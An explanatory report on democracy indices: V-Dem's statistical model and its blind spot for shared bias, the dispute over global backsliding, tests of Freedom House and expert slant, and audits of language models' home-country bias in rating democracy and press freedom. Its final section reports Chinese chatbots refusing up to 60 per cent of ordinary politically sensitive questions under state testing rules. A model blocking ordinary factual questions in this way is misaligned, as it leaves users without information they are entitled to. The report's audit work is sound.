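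Where bridging and vignettes are scarce, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. V-Dem starts each estimate from the average of the raw scores, weighted by how confident the coders said they were, and then adjusts it as far as the evidence allows. It is more conventional to start every country at the world average. When Pemstein and colleagues tried that for political killings in the Netherlands, the estimate fell for 2013 and 2014, the only years in which every coder had given the country a perfect score. Starting from the raw scores avoids such results, but it initially assumes that all coders use the scale alike. That assumption goes largely uncorrected if two countries' experts have rated few of the same cases.

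### How to read the uncertainty interval

Many combinations of true levels and thresholds could have produced the scores that V-Dem received. Its software draws 1,800 plausible values for each country's level, with more draws where the probability is higher. V-Dem publishes the median as its estimate. The interval is the narrowest range that holds 68 per cent of the probability. For a bell curve, that range is one standard deviation on either side of the median.

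The interval's width depends on the number of coders, how reliable they are and how much they disagree. Suppose five coders all have β = 1 and V-Dem knew their exact impressions. The best estimate would be the average of six numbers, the five impressions and the starting value, and its standard deviation would be 1/√6, or about 0.41. With two coders it would be 1/√3, or about 0.58. Real intervals tend to be wider, because a score shows only which band an impression fell into, and the bands are also estimates.

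Repeated scores could make the intervals too narrow. If five experts each give Norway the top score for 60 years running, that looks like 300 separate judgements, though each expert probably made only one and applied it to the whole period. V-Dem therefore treats any stretch in which no expert changes a score as a single observation.

According to the model, there is nearly one chance in three that the true value lies outside a 68 per cent interval. V-Dem advises users that when two intervals do not overlap, they can be confident that the difference is more than measurement error. This test is fairly lenient. If two countries have estimates of 0.38 and 0.48, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, their intervals just touch. If the errors are also independent, the probability that the second country is higher is about 92 per cent, below the 95 per cent that many researchers require. Overlapping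 intervals do not show that two countries are equal, either. With estimates of 0.38 and 0.46 and the same standard deviations, the intervals overlap, but the probability that the second country is higher is still 87 per cent. Pemstein and colleagues recommend computing such probabilities from the draws, which V-Dem publishes in full.

V-Dem's *Cautionary notes* strongly advise against using any estimate based on three or fewer ratings, because a score can change when an expert leaves the project even if nothing in the country has changed.

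A mistake that all the coders share does not widen the interval, because it produces no disagreement.

### A shift that everyone shares

It's possible to prove that no quantity of scores can reveal a shift common to all coders. Let τ_k be a coder's threshold on the original scale, before the division by σ. The formula then reads:

Pr(score = k) = Φ((τ_k − z)/σ) − Φ((τ_(k−1) − z)/σ)

Now add a constant c to the true level of every country in every year, and to every threshold of every coder. The first numerator becomes (τ_k + c) − (z + c), which is τ_k − z again. The second is unchanged for the same reason. Every probability therefore stays exactly as it was, for every coder and every country, and so does the likelihood of the whole set of scores. (In terms of γ and β, each γ rises by βc, and γ_k + βc − β(z + c) is again γ_k − βz.)

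In the example, c = 1 would put the country at 1.5, A's thresholds at 0, 1 and 2, and B's at 0.5, 1.75 and 2.5, and the table of percentages would not change. Freer countries rated by stricter coders get the same scores as less free countries rated by more lenient coders. Recruiting more coders doesn't help tell these cases apart, and neither do vignettes, because the levels of the invented countries can shift too.

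Exams have the same problem. Dexterities' *Comparing parameter estimates from dexter* (2018) explains that, in a simpler model of test results, subtracting the same constant from the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties leaves every probability unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. V-Dem sets its zero point by assumption, partly through the starting values for countries and partly by placing the vignettes between −1.5 and 1.5.

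For many purposes, a shift that affects all countries equally is harmless, because it cancels when we subtract one country's level from another's, or last year's from this year's. It matters when somebody describes the numbers in words. V-Dem also translates its estimates back into the wording of the original questions, by working out which answer a typical coder would give. If typical coders apply that wording more strictly than intended, the translated estimates will be too strict as well.

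A shift that affects only one country is more serious, and it is closer to what India's government alleges. Suppose India's true level is z and every coder sees it as lower by an amount c. Each score is then exactly as likely as it would be if unbiased coders rated a country whose true level was z − c, so the scores alone can't show whether India is judged too harshly or is less democratic. Even perfect estimates of the coders' thresholds from vignettes may not reveal the error, because it concerns India and not the scale. Comparing India with Pakistan doesn't remove it either, unless coders judge Pakistan too harshly by the same amount. Disagreement among coders may reveal the bias if only some of them have it, but if they all do, finding it takes evidence from outside the scores.

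Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that their approach largely assumes away systematic biases other than differences in thresholds. V-Dem guards against such biases mostly through recruitment. It aims for at least three nationals or permanent residents among every five experts and rejects people with close ties to parties or governments. These rules are sensible but can't guarantee that the experts' remaining errors cancel out.

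### Editorial review and observable facts

Freedom House relies on discussion among its analysts, rather than a formula, to keep its standards consistent. A reviewer who sees many countries can notice that one analyst is unusually strict and ask why. Discussion can also correct an error that all the analysts share, if someone raises a fact the others missed. V-Dem's statistical correction cannot do that because it uses only the scores. Maerz and Weidmann point out in a 2026 conference abstract that V-Dem's experts do not record the factual basis for their scores.

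Experts who discuss their scores no longer give independent ratings. Five experts who separately choose a 2 provide five pieces of evidence. If they choose it after a meeting, they may all be following the most senior or most persuasive person, and their agreement is little help in estimating how uncertain the score is. This is why V-Dem has each expert work alone and almost never overrules one. Over ten years it has discarded the ratings of fewer than a dozen of its 5,000 or so experts.

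Review can also be hard to check from outside. Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *Varieties of Measurement*, examined the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, a German project in which a country's scores pass through a second expert, regional reviewers and finally a panel of the project's board. The project names most of its experts and publishes a report on each country, but it does not disclose when or why reviewers changed a score. Skaaning helped develop two rival datasets, V-Dem and the Lexical Index, but this criticism is easy to verify. The EIU's team adjusts scores in a similar way and publishes less. Because the reviewers' shared standard becomes the standard of the index, review moves the problem of a common shift from the coders to the reviewers.

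A project can instead rely mostly on facts in the public record, as the Lexical Index and Boix-Miller-Rosato do, so that strict and lenient coders should give the same answer. These two datasets need few coders and no vignettes, and they can use constitutions and histories to go back to 1800 or earlier.

Measures confined to documented facts lose much detail. The Boix-Miller-Rosato dataset classifies each country only as a democracy or not, so its rating can stay the same for years while a democracy deteriorates, and it doesn't show which condition for democracy a country failed. It also still requires judgement about whether voting was free and fair. The bigger problem is that the public record is incomplete. Many governments that kill their opponents work hard to conceal it, as Pemstein and colleagues note, so relying on documented facts would give better ratings to the ones that conceal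 it best. Censorship and intimidation raise the same difficulty.

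## Can a bias shared by most experts be detected?

Expert ratings alone cannot reveal an error that all the experts share. Observable facts can serve as a check on the ratings, though they are a poor replacement for them. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) used such facts to check the claim that democracy is declining worldwide. Their paper set off a dispute in which several teams tested democracy experts for a shared bias.

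### Election results and expert ratings

The average scores of V-Dem and Freedom House slipped in the 2010s. If each year's average is the true level plus whatever bias the experts share, then:

change in average score = change in true level + change in shared bias

A constant bias cancels out in this sum, but experts who have grown gloomier would report a decline even if nothing had changed. Little and Meng suggest that this could happen because more news coverage makes the same amount of undemocratic conduct more visible, and because public alarm may lead experts to judge it more severely. V-Dem's measurement model cannot remove such a drift because it assumes that each coder's standards stay the same over time.

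Little and Meng therefore collected facts that take little judgement to record. They reasoned that leaders undermine democracy mainly to stay in power, so if more of them were succeeding, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections. But ruling parties had been losing at a roughly constant rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' average share of votes and seats had fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay on 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. Governments had jailed more journalists since 2000, but killings of journalists had fallen since about 2008. An average of 12 indicators was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been.

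Little and Meng concluded that expert bias probably explains part of the gap. They accepted that leaders may have switched to subtler methods, but argued that people who claim a large global decline have to prove it. They also acknowledged that if governments had become less popular, fair elections would have removed more of them, so a flat rate of defeat could hide growing manipulation. They knew of no evidence that this had happened.

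### V-Dem's reply

In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who include V-Dem's director, replied on V-Dem's behalf. They point out that "objective" data also involve judgement. In an elections database that Little and Meng used, pairs of coders agreed in 83 per cent of cases on average, but in only 58 per cent on the worst indicator. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If every coder counted a country as democratic because its official name included the word "democratic", they would all agree, but they would wrongly classify North Korea as a democracy.

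The 12-indicator average gives some strange results for individual countries. China has a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, largely because its constitution limited leaders' terms and most of the other indicators were missing. Little and Meng had warned against using the average for single countries. That is a fair defence for random errors, which roughly cancel across the world. But errors that grow over time in many countries do not cancel, and Knutsen and colleagues argue that the average contains such errors. In their account, modern autocrats put pressure on courts and newspapers rather than stuffing ballot boxes, so election results are a weaker measure of democracy than they used to be. V-Dem's own data fit this account, with declines most common in freedom of expression and least common in the conduct of elections. The data would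 also show this pattern if experts had become harsher mainly in judging how governments treat their critics.

Knutsen and colleagues then looked for signs that V-Dem's experts had become more pessimistic. General pessimism should lower scores almost everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 the electoral index fell clearly in only 32 countries. It rose in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Experts can also revise their old scores, and those who had become more pessimistic might want to lower them. Fewer than 1.4 per cent had revised scores since 2019, and their new scores were not consistently lower.

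These are good reasons to doubt that a mood among experts has affected scores for every country equally. They are weaker evidence against a mood about countries in the news, such as Hungary or India. Experts who seldom revise their scores might also leave old ones unchanged even if their standards had changed.

### Predicting the experts' scores

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), asked more narrowly whether experts still apply the standards they used before backsliding became a popular subject. They gathered 26 observable features of 167 countries, such as whether several parties compete and how votes and seats are divided. They then trained a random forest to reproduce each project's scores from these features, using only the years before 2000. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases through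 a series of simple tests. Finally, they used it to predict scores for later years from the same features. If the experts' standards had not changed, and the features still meant what they used to, the predictions should match the real scores.

| Project | Last year compared | Actual world average | Predicted world average |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem electoral index | 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 |
| Polity | 2018 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
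| Freedom House | 2022 | 0.526 | 0.641 |

All the scores run from 0 to 1. The gap between V-Dem's averages and the predictions is small, and nearly all the averages lie within the predictions' margin of uncertainty. But the disputed decline is also small. V-Dem's average fell by 0.037 between 2012 and 2022, while the predicted average rose by 0.009. V-Dem's scores for India, Hungary and Turkey, among other countries, have become noticeably lower than those predicted from observable facts.

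Freedom House's gap is more than twice as large and opens after 2005. Around then, it reworded some of its questions and guidelines and increased its analysts from 14 to 23, so the gap may reflect a change in procedure rather than in its analysts' mood. Either way, Weitzel and colleagues doubt that its scores reliably track change over time. They find some support for Little and Meng's suspicion and think "stasis" describes the world better than backsliding, even though two of them also signed V-Dem's reply.

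This method can reveal a change in experts' standards but not a constant bias. If experts were already too hard on India before 2000, the random forest learned the same bias. A gap is also not necessarily bias, because India could have become less democratic in ways that election data don't capture. Weitzel and colleagues reply that a serious loss of press freedom should eventually help the ruling party at the polls. That is plausible, but an unpopular government might need a compliant press just to keep its vote steady.

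### An experiment with restaurants

Experts who are pessimistic about democracy worldwide also tend to be pessimistic about the country they study. Their view of the world may influence their view of the country, as Little and Meng suspect, or they may generalise from the country they know. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on V-Dem's experts that tested these explanations.

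In 2024, 334 experts, about a fifth of those eligible, took a short survey on how democracy had changed over the past decade, both worldwide and in their main country. The survey also included a question on whether restaurants in that country had got better or worse, to test whether pessimism about democracy extended to an unrelated subject. The researchers converted the five answer options to a scale from 0 for a substantial decline to 1 for a substantial improvement, with 0.5 meaning no real change.

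About half the experts, chosen at random, answered the global question first, and the rest answered it after the two about their own country. Since 88 per cent believed that democracy had declined worldwide, the global question would have reminded most of them of bad news. If that reminder affects how experts judge their own country, those who saw the global question first should give gloomier answers about it.

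| Trend in the expert's country | Local questions first | Global question first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The reminder made experts gloomier about restaurants but had no clear effect on their view of democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep their general mood from affecting their judgement of the subject they know best. The data do not quite establish this, because both effects point the same way and the gap between them could easily be chance (0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12). A sample of this size had an 87 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10, but only a 34 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.05. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment cannot rule out a small one.

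Marquardt and colleagues also compared the survey answers with the experts' actual coding. They calculated how much each expert's V-Dem scores for their main country changed between about 2012 and 2023, counting a move from the bottom category to the top as 1, and compared experts on the same country. For the questions behind V-Dem's liberal index, the most optimistic answer about the expert's own country was associated with a score change 0.16 higher than the most pessimistic answer. The difference was 0.09 for views of the past global trend and 0.05 for expectations about the next decade. On the eight questions that seemed most open to bias, mostly because they were vague, the difference for the past global trend was 0.12.

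Experts' scores thus follow their view of the country more closely than their view of the world, and Marquardt and colleagues conclude that global pessimism plays a minor role at most. This seems right for a single country with a steep decline, but less certain for the world average. The experts' mean answer on the past global trend was 0.18, which is 0.32 below "no change". Multiplying 0.32 by 0.09 gives about 0.03, which matches the average fall in these experts' scores. So if pessimism caused the whole correlation, it could account for the whole average decline. Nothing in the study shows that it did, but an effect of this size would matter.

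The experiment also could not measure how years of alarming news had already affected the experts, because both groups had lived through them. Nor could it measure any bias other than global pessimism. If all of V-Dem's experts on India disliked the Indian government, or all those on China brought liberal assumptions to their work, random assignment would spread them across both groups and their bias would cancel out in the comparison. The result therefore neither supports nor refutes the Indian and Chinese governments' complaints.

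### Does Freedom House favour America's allies?

In an audit of national slant, the most troublesome bias in a reference standard would be a national one, for example if Freedom House tended to rate countries friendly to the United States too generously.

Bollen and Paxton (2000), in *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy*, tested whether individual raters had slants at all. They took eight measures of democracy from 1972 to 1988, the work of three judges: Raymond Gastil and Leonard Sussman of Freedom House, and Arthur Banks, who ran a separate data archive. Their model splits each rating into three parts:

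rating = a × democracy + b × the judge's own slant + random error

The weights a and b can differ between measures. Gastil's ratings of political rights and civil liberties should agree partly because both reflect conditions in the country. If they agree more closely than the other judges' ratings can account for, the excess probably comes from Gastil. Bollen and Paxton found such judge-specific errors throughout the 17 years, and the errors were related to characteristics of the countries. They could have come from the largely Western publications the judges read, the weight the judges gave to particular events, or the way they turned an impression into a number.

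In *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices* (2016), Steiner tested whether a country's ties to the United States, such as similar alliances, explained the differences between Freedom House's ratings and those of other indices. For the years before 1988, he found strong and consistent evidence of a substantial bias towards countries with closer ties. After 1989 the evidence was weaker and less consistent. The timing may matter, because Gastil had been Freedom House's only coder for many years, and a new coordinator took over with the 1989–90 edition. Most of the later data stop in 2000, and Steiner urges caution in extending the findings to newer ratings. An auditor should be wary of Freedom House's Cold War scores but cannot assume that its current ones have the same bias.

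Both methods can miss a bias that all the raters share. Steiner deliberately leaves aside a possible common "Western" bias. If every index favoured American allies equally, comparing the indices would not reveal it. Bollen and Paxton's model would treat a slant common to all three judges as part of democracy itself.

### Three meanings of "objective"

Some of this dispute comes from using "objectivity" in several senses. Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, separates three. Agent objectivity concerns whether people can set aside attachments that might distort their judgement. Methodological objectivity concerns the reliability of procedures. Ontological objectivity concerns whether the result is correct about the thing being measured, in this case democracy.

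Little and Meng question the experts themselves, and V-Dem responds largely by citing its methods. Neither argument shows that a score measures democracy accurately. An index built from public facts can still give China a perfect score, so replacing experts with election statistics may remove one source of bias without producing a better measure.

Crasnow doubts that any single set of facts can settle the matter, and compares measuring democracy with measuring temperature. Scientists needed to know how temperature relates to pressure and volume before they could calibrate a thermometer, but they could not study those relations properly without one, so they improved the instrument and the theory alternately. Similarly, a measure of democracy has what Crasnow calls coherence objectivity to the extent that it fits with theory, other findings and successful use. One such finding is that democracies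 do not go to war with each other, so if a measure classed two warring countries as democracies, that result would need a good explanation. Crasnow says that coherence objectivity neither vindicates V-Dem nor settles whether democracy is declining.

Coherence is a reasonable aim for a measure, but it is a weak test for shared bias. Political scientists have studied peace between democracies using democracy ratings from their own profession, so the same bias could affect both the measure and the finding that supports it. Crasnow notes that researchers in the field come mostly from Western democracies and treat democracy as good. A critic in Beijing could accept that their work is coherent and still reject its assumptions.

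### Tests that can expose a shared bias

A test can expose a shared bias only if it includes something the bias does not affect, such as a different group of raters. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) used surveys by Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy. In 2023, 544 political scientists at American universities said whether V-Dem had ever invited them to code. On average, those it had invited rated 12 of 13 countries as more democratic than the others did, so V-Dem does not seem to recruit the most pessimistic political scientists. Political scientists also rated American democracy about 10 points out of 100 higher than the public did. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that comparing experts with their colleagues would miss a bias shared by the whole discipline.

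Comparing raters with opposing political sympathies would provide a stronger check. If supporters and opponents of India's government both reported that the press had lost freedom, hostility to the government could not explain their agreement. If they disagreed, the size of the gap would show how much political sympathy affects the ratings, though not which side was right.

Researchers could also hide or change the country's name. They could give experts a description of how a government treated its critics, telling half that it happened in India and half that it happened in Pakistan. Lower scores for the Indian version would show that the experts judged India more harshly than Pakistan, even if all of them had shared that bias for decades. *Poli-Bias* swapped names in this way to test language models. The method is harder to use with specialists, who may recognise a real case from its details.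 It also tests only how experts judge the facts they are given, and their bias may come from which facts reach them.

Opened archives, court records and leaked documents sometimes show later how far a government censored the press or interfered in an election. Researchers can compare this evidence with the scores experts gave before it emerged. Errors in the same direction across many cases would point to a shared bias.

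## Do language models rate their home countries more kindly?

Researchers have given language models the questions behind several expert indices and compared the models' scores with the experts'. This comparison can help detect home bias, the amount by which a model rates its country of origin more favourably than its ratings of other countries would predict. Suppose a model scores most countries 10 points below an index but its own country only 2 points below. It still rates its home country lower than the experts do, but it has a home bias of +8 points. An auditor therefore needs the model's scores for the other countries to estimate home bias.

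### Strict and lenient models

Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, asked two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to score 171 countries for 2023 on 53 V-Dem indicators. Both models used V-Dem's own question wording and answer scales. The scoring cost less than €150, while human coders would probably have cost tens of thousands of euros.

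The correlation between a model's 53 scores for a country and V-Dem's averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama, so both models were moderately good at identifying which parts of a country's political system were stronger or weaker. Correlation doesn't capture overall strictness, but the models differed there too. GPT-4o was stricter than V-Dem, scoring countries 0.28 points lower on average, while Llama was more lenient, scoring them 0.50 points higher. These gaps are large on scales that mostly run from 0 to 3 or 4. They were also consistent, with GPT-4o below V-Dem for about 80 per cent of countries and Llama above it for 97 per cent.

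Model origin can't explain this difference, because both models are American. It looks more like the difference between two human coders with different thresholds. An auditor who tested only Llama, and only on India, would have found an apparent slant in India's favour, although Llama gave lenient scores to nearly every country. Weidmann and colleagues suggest combining the models' scores through a measurement model like V-Dem's. This might be easier than with human experts, because every model can score every country, so the project would not need bridge coders.

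Both models scored countries very close to V-Dem where its experts agree, and differed from it most where they disagree, which tends to be in poorer and less democratic countries. On the disputed countries, GPT-4o scored lower than V-Dem and Llama scored higher. The scale could explain part of Llama's pattern, since a lenient coder can't score Denmark above the maximum. It would not explain GPT-4o's pattern, because GPT-4o could have scored Denmark much lower and mostly didn't. This matters for measuring home bias because scores are likely to deviate more for an authoritarian home country than for a democratic one, whoever built the model.

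Averaging the two models reduced the deviation to about 0.1 for both easy and difficult countries. This worked because their deviations happened to be in opposite directions, which nobody could have known without the V-Dem scores.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated the test in September with three newer systems. GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost OpenAI model, and Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model from Alibaba. JEV, from TypeSafe, returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text.

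| Model | Average correlation with V-Dem | Average deviation | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% |
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% |

Denney and DiGiuseppe recalculated the figures for the two older models, which is why GPT-4o's figure here is 0.63. All three newer models scored countries slightly lower than V-Dem did, so Llama's leniency does not seem to be typical. The correlations improved little over two years of model development, although none of the three is among the strongest models available. Denney and DiGiuseppe did not test for home bias, but they or others could easily do so because they already have a Chinese model's scores for 171 countries.

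### Are the models repeating the index?

V-Dem's published scores may have been in the models' training data. Weidmann and colleagues tried to rule this out by using a release of V-Dem that came out after both models' training data ended. This precaution was weaker than it looks because, according to Denney and DiGiuseppe's figures, only 877 of the 9,041 scores had changed since the previous year. A model that had memorised the older release would already have had about 90 per cent of the answers. Denney and DiGiuseppe also warn that the newer systems' training data could have included the 2023 scores themselves.

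In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four models score the power of the state and of society in 12 countries, and compared the results with V-Dem. Because V-Dem is almost certainly in the training data, he treats agreement as a sign of consistency with expert opinion, not of accuracy. The models matched V-Dem exactly only about half the time, so they were clearly not just reciting its scores, but partial recall would still make them look better than they are. The same caution applies to all of these correlations.

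### Six models and the press freedom index

*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of home bias against an index. It uses the World Press Freedom Index, which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders compiles from a questionnaire to journalists, researchers and human rights defenders. In early 2025 the researchers put the questionnaire's 117 questions about each of 180 countries to six models, all since superseded: GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 from the United States, DeepSeek and Qwen 2.5 from China, Mistral Large from France, and Falcon 180B from the United Arab Emirates.

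A typical question is whether a country's broadcast licensing process is transparent, with five answers from "Yes, completely" to "No, not at all". The best answer earns 100 points and the worst 0, with the others evenly spaced. The questions fall into five areas (political, legal, economic, sociocultural and safety), and a country's overall score is the average of the five. Loaiza and colleagues used this scoring but left out the index's count of attacks on journalists, which makes up a fifteenth of the real score.

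They began with the plain difference between a model and the index:

deviation = model's score − index score

On average, every model scored countries below the index, by 16.8 points for GPT-4 and Gemini, 16.6 for Falcon, 16.0 for Qwen, 11.9 for Mistral and 5.6 for DeepSeek. According to the paper's abstract, the models each underrated 71 to 93 per cent of countries, but the results in the paper range from 71 per cent for DeepSeek to 97 per cent for GPT-4.

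The deviation also depended on how free a country's press was. Loaiza and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model, leaving out its home country:

expected deviation = a + b × index score

The slope b was negative for all six models, so they underrated free countries the most. It was −0.18 for DeepSeek and −0.67 for Falcon. For a country that scores 80 on the index, DeepSeek's line predicts a rating about 10 points too low, and Falcon's line predicts a rating about 33 points too low. For a country that scores 30, both lines predict a rating within a point of the index.

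Loaiza and colleagues suggest that journalists in free countries can report attacks on the press, while censors elsewhere suppress such reports, so the training data contains more bad news about free countries. This is plausible, but a negative slope can also arise in other ways. The questionnaire's "No opinion" option sits in the middle of the scale, so a model that often chose it would rate free countries too low and unfree countries too high. Random error in the index has a similar effect. If the index scores a country too high, the country will look both freer and more underrated than it is.

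Home bias is what remains after these two steps:

home bias = deviation for the home country − expected deviation

### Two sets of estimates

The paper's main text and appendix give very different figures for home bias. The last column of the table below is a rough recalculation, explained underneath.

| Model | Home country | Main text | Appendix | Appendix, with the slope removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
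| DeepSeek | China | 11.5 | 26.5 | 20.6 |
| Qwen | China | 9.2 | not given | – |
| Gemini | United States | 9.5 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 | United States | 8.1 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Mistral | France | 2.3 | −2.9 | 4.3 |
| Falcon | UAE | 1.9 | 18.0 | 1.2 |

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of Mistral's home bias. According to the chart caption, Mistral rates France below its own baseline, but in the text the bias is small and positive, and significant only at the 10 per cent level.

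Most of the conflict disappears if the appendix compares each home country with the model's average deviation rather than with the model's line. The equation printed in the paper does this, as it has no term for a model's slope. The choice matters for Falcon, whose average deviation is −16.6. The appendix puts the UAE 18.0 points above that average, or 1.4 points above the index. The UAE scored about 31 on the 2024 index, and for a country with that score Falcon's line predicts a deviation of 21.1 − 0.674 × 31, or about +0.2. Measured against this line, the home bias is only 1.2 points, so Falcon rated the UAE much as it rated other countries with little press freedom.

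The other figures in the last column come from the same correction, using 2024 index scores of about 23 for China, 67 for the United States and 79 for France. Four of the five are within about 2 points of the figures in the main text. Mistral's figure changes sign because France has a freer press than most countries. Mistral underrated France by more than it underrated the average country, but by less than its line predicts for a country with a press that free.

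The main text's figure for DeepSeek's home bias, 11.5, is still inconsistent with the other results. Loaiza and colleagues report that DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above the index. DeepSeek's line predicts a deviation of almost zero for a country with China's score, so its home bias should be about 20.

That larger figure is also uncertain, because it depends on the order of the answers. The original questionnaire always lists the best answer first, so a model that tends to choose the first option would appear to rate countries generously. Loaiza and colleagues repeated the survey for 22 countries with the answers shuffled, and report that this did not significantly alter their results. In the two runs that the appendix labels as randomised, DeepSeek still rated China above the index, but by only 6 to 8 points, down from 21. Allowing for the slope in the shuffled data reduces the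 home bias to roughly 5 to 7 points. DeepSeek probably did favour China, but the estimate ranges from about 5 points to about 20, depending on the order of the answers.

The American models' ratings of the United States changed less when the answers were shuffled and remained about 9 to 15 points below the index. Their home bias is positive only because they rated comparable countries even further below it.

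### Is it the home country that matters?

Each model has only one home country, so its home bias is estimated from a single deviation. Every country will lie above or below a model's line for reasons unrelated to who built the model. DeepSeek's line explains only 7 per cent of the variation in its deviations, so many countries lie well away from it. The paper's significance tests do not seem to allow for this scatter, since the standard error on each home effect is identical to the one on the model's average deviation. A better test would treat each of the 180 countries in turn as the home country. The result would be impressive if China had the largest "home bias" in DeepSeek's ratings, but not if it came twentieth.

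The six models also come from only four countries. The evidence is better for China and the United States, which have two models each, than for France and the UAE, which have one each and estimates close to zero. Some models also favour countries other than their own. The appendix reports that Qwen, a Chinese model, was favourable to the United States and was one of the two models most favourable to the UAE, along with Falcon.

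Familiarity might explain the American result. A model trained on a great deal of text about the United States, possibly including its published index scores, should rate the country closer to the index. Because these models underrate most countries, that would mean a higher rating, which the calculation would count as home bias. Qwen's favourable rating of the United States is more consistent with familiarity than with national loyalty. Familiarity doesn't explain DeepSeek's rating of China, which was above the index, because better recall would have lowered it.

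Reporters Without Borders may be too harsh on China, which would make a fair model look biased towards it, as with the expert ratings of India. It is based in Paris, so a critic could also suspect it of leniency towards France, which would hide some of Mistral's home bias. Loaiza and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single index, but they also found that Gemini and Falcon were biased against China by the same measure. An error in China's index score can't explain why the Chinese models rated the country so much higher than those two did, so this gap is more convincing evidence of home bias than the estimate for any one model.

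### Evidence from other measures

No one seems to have published a replication of these results using V-Dem, Freedom House or any other index. The closest evidence is about political leaders, and it is mixed. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) measured how favourably models responded to leaders from many countries and found no statistically significant preference for leaders from a model's own country. Qwen did not unduly favour Chinese leaders, and Mistral did not unduly favour French ones. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

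These results don't necessarily contradict Loaiza and colleagues. A model can be neutral about a country's president and still describe its press as freer than it is, and both the Qwen and the DeepSeek models have changed considerably between versions. But the results are a reason not to assume that a model with a home bias on one subject will have it on others.

A replication would be most useful with an index that publishes its answers to each question, as V-Dem does and Reporters Without Borders does not. An auditor could then see whether a Chinese model rates China generously on everything or only on certain topics, such as censorship. It would be best to do this soon, because Maerz and Weidmann have proposed a pilot in which an OpenAI model with web access drafts background notes and provisional scores for V-Dem's experts to check. This could make the scores easier to verify, but if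 experts tend to accept the drafts, any slant in the model will enter V-Dem's scores, and later audits of that model against them will underestimate it.

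## What have audits of Chinese models found?

A Chinese company has to satisfy the government about a chatbot's political answers before offering it to the public. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Besides requiring "core socialist values", Article 4 bans content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The ban on harming the nation's image is the broadest because it can cover true statements.

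### The tests a service must pass

Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. Pan and Xu cite the regulator's figure of 238 services that completed this process in 2024. By November 2025 the total was 611, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a think tank in Bratislava.

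The current tests come from a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. As CEIAS describes them, a provider submits 2,000 test questions covering the standard's risk categories, one of which is violating core socialist values. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90 per cent, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless questions. A commercial guide to the standard by Tech Jacks Solutions lists another test, in which the service must refuse at least 95 per cent of 300 questions that it ought to refuse. The provider also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords.

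The keywords and the harmless questions are not public, and CEIAS thinks companies probably write the harmless questions themselves. A model could therefore pass while refusing many ordinary questions that touch on a sensitive subject. Developers also have some choice, because the tests accept either a refusal or an approved answer to many political questions.

According to Pan and Xu, the regulator ran a campaign of checks from April to July 2025, then reported that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. But it is unclear how far China can enforce the standard's stricter measures in such a competitive industry, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, an annotated translation from Georgetown University.

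### Refusals, short answers and errors

Pan and Xu drew their 145 questions from three records of what the Chinese government suppresses: events it censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages it blocked individually before blocking the whole Chinese edition in 2015. Thirty questions covered less sensitive subjects, such as regulations and top leaders, where the government allows discussion or publishes its own account.

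Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models and five American ones. Each conversation contained all the questions in a random order. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even with refusals excluded.

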